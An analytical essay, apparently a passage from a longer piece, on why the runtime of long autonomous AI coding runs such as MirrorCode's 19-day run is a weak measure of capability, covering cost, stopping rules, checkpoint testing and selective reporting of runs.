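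Accounts differ on whether models solved the largest programs. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, no model solved any of them. Clark quotes the benchmark's researchers as saying that AI "successfully reimplemented" large programs, including Claude Opus 4.7's version of pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines. The two sources may define success differently, since the researchers also say that models successfully rebuilt gotree, although the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. By Clark's account, at least one run passed every test on 17 of the 25 programs, and four more programs had a run above 99 percent. The 19-day run could therefore have ended with a nearly perfect program or with one far from it.

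The 14-hour gotree run is the better-supported achievement, although the other run lasted 33 times as long. The longer run cost about ten times as much in total but less per hour ($5.70 compared with $17.90). A cheaper model or more time spent waiting for slow tests could explain the lower hourly cost.

The 19-day run lasted 456 hours, or about 11 working weeks for one person. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months, so the agent may have used as many hours as a person would, or more. The gotree run, however, took far less time than the estimate for a person.

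A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter objected that the programs in these tasks are mostly collections of standard functions, which a model can write one at a time with little need for an overall design. The researchers had already argued, in a passage that Clark quotes, that an agent without the source code has to devise a structure for the whole program. The objection seems stronger for a toolkit with 40 separate commands than for a language like pkl, where most features share the same core.

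| Run | Without human help | One coherent task | Met a stated standard | A person would need at least as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 hours | "Minimal oversight" | One application | No standard named | Probably |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 24 hours | Yes, according to OpenAI | Not described | Tests not named | Unknown |
| MirrorCode, 19 days | Yes | One program | Result not given | Unclear |
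| MirrorCode, 14 hours | Yes | One program, about 40 commands | 2,000 of 2,001 tests | Yes, by Epoch AI's estimate |

Under the leaderboard's seven-day limit, a run like the 19-day one would now end with whatever it had produced by then.

### Why slower systems look better

When two systems build the same program, the slower one's longer run can look more impressive, even though customers pay extra for speed. Anthropic, for example, charges more for a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. A company that used it would get the same program but report a shorter run.

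Better models can also need less time. *Compiled Agency* (2026) had coding agents write and improve programs that play computer games. In a dungeon game, GPT-6 Astra's programs reached a score of 75 out of 80 by their fifth to eighth version, sooner than other models' programs levelled off. "Days of continuous improvement" may therefore mean that an agent improved slowly.

When an experimenter fixes the length of a run, that length does not measure progress. *ASIWorld* (2026) gave each system seven hours of autonomous play in a survival game. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, spent the early hours reading guides and debugging scripts, then completed all four stages of a shelter in rapid bursts. Systems that mainly issued one command at a time reached a few early goals and made no further progress.

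A buyer who judges agents by how long they run would favour the one with the slower model, the longer waits for tests or the most repeated work, although companies have reason to avoid waste because customers pay for it.

### Endurance as an ability

Working for a long time without losing track of the task is still useful, because a model that can't do so can't finish a project that takes a day of work, however skilled it is at each step. Edwards notes that earlier agents typically lost coherence over long periods. OpenAI says that compaction lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max finish work that would previously have failed when the conversation outgrew the context window.

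Atlas shows that stopping too early can limit a model's results. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the hidden tests. When Lyu and colleagues told it to try out the original program's whole interface before writing any code, and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing, it passed 75 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol, two generations newer, worked for longer without the instruction and passed 88 percent. Lyu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be better at long tasks. The model that worked for longer did better here, but it probably also wrote better code.

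Larger budgets matter for the same reason. Epoch AI says many benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. At its average spending rate, the gotree run would have reached $10 after about 34 minutes. Such a limit would have made the model look incapable of a task it almost completed.

However, a harness that restarts its agents can run for 20 hours without any one conversation lasting that long, so a long run does not always show the model's endurance. Lyu and colleagues compared an agent that kept one long conversation going with a chain of agents that each started with an empty conversation and took over the existing code. On all three hard tasks they tested, the chain improved faster at first. The agent in the long conversation tended to make small edits to the same code with little improvement.

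A model that keeps working does not always keep improving its program. *SlopCodeBench* (March 2026) had agents extend their own code through a series of checkpoints. Each checkpoint cost more than the last without a matching gain in correctness, and no combination of model and harness passed every checkpoint of any problem. Newer models may do better.

### Telling endurance from delay

To check whether the later hours of a run were useful, researchers can save the program at regular intervals and run the same hidden tests on every copy. Lyu and colleagues did this every five minutes. In one extended run, the program passed 706 of 949 hidden tests after 10.5 hours and 714 after 20 hours. The first period added about 67 tests an hour, and the second added fewer than one. An announcement of "20 hours of autonomous work" would be accurate, but it would not show that the program's test results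 had barely improved since about halfway through.

The last few tests are often the hardest, and a benchmark such as MirrorCode gives no credit until all of them pass, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the agent was wasting time. It helps to check whether the agent is passing tests for the first time or recovering ones it had broken. *Compiled Agency* did this with game seeds, which are fixed random starting points. In a typical session, the score on seeds that the agent hadn't seen reached 90% of its final level within the first 25% to 40% of the time. In the final third, almost all the gains came from seeds that the program had won before and then lost.

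The same study found that agents playing StarCraft II did keep improving with longer work against opponents at the edge of their ability, though their progress levelled off against opponents within their reach. Extra hours are therefore most informative on tasks that a model can only just manage, and readers can't tell whether a task is of that kind if the announcement doesn't name it.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines when an agent should have stopped. For each run, it identifies the earliest version of the code that already passed the hidden tests. If a 30-hour run reached such a version after 12 hours, the remaining 18 hours added nothing that the tests could detect. Agents can't see the hidden tests, so the study also examines stopping rules that they could follow. Under one rule, the agent submits the code as soon as its own tests pass. Under a more cautious rule, it first runs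 its tests a second time without changing the code. Results from *FeatureArc* suggest that either rule could end a run too early, because an agent's own tests often pass on incorrect code.

### Runs that nobody announces

Companies seldom announce failed runs, so the runtimes they publish are selective, as are the results. Anthropic wrote that it had "observed" runs of more than 30 hours, and OpenAI wrote the same of runs of more than 24 hours, but neither said how many runs it had looked at. If they were reporting unusually long runs, the figures depend on how many they looked at, because a larger sample is likely to include longer runs.

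Suppose the average run lasts two hours, and every run that is still going has the same chance of ending in the next minute. The longest of n runs then lasts, on average, about

2 × (ln n + 0.58)

hours, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 10 hours for a hundred runs, 15 for a thousand and 29 for a million. A company could double its longest runtime by watching more runs, without improving its model. Real run lengths won't follow this formula exactly, but with almost any pattern the longest run gets longer as the number of runs grows.

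MirrorCode's solve rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. For 17 of the 25 programs, or 68 percent, at least one run by any model produced a full solution. The average solve rate was 56 percent for the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, and 32 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A company could announce any of the solved programs and leave out the failed attempts. The 19-day run is unusual because its length became a headline without any claim that it had succeeded.

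Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how many attempts to make and reporting all of them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* averages eight independent attempts at each series of requests. Lyu and colleagues plan to release the raw logs and the score of every saved copy from every run in their paper. Readers will then be able to see which runs were still improving when time ran out and which had stopped improving hours earlier.
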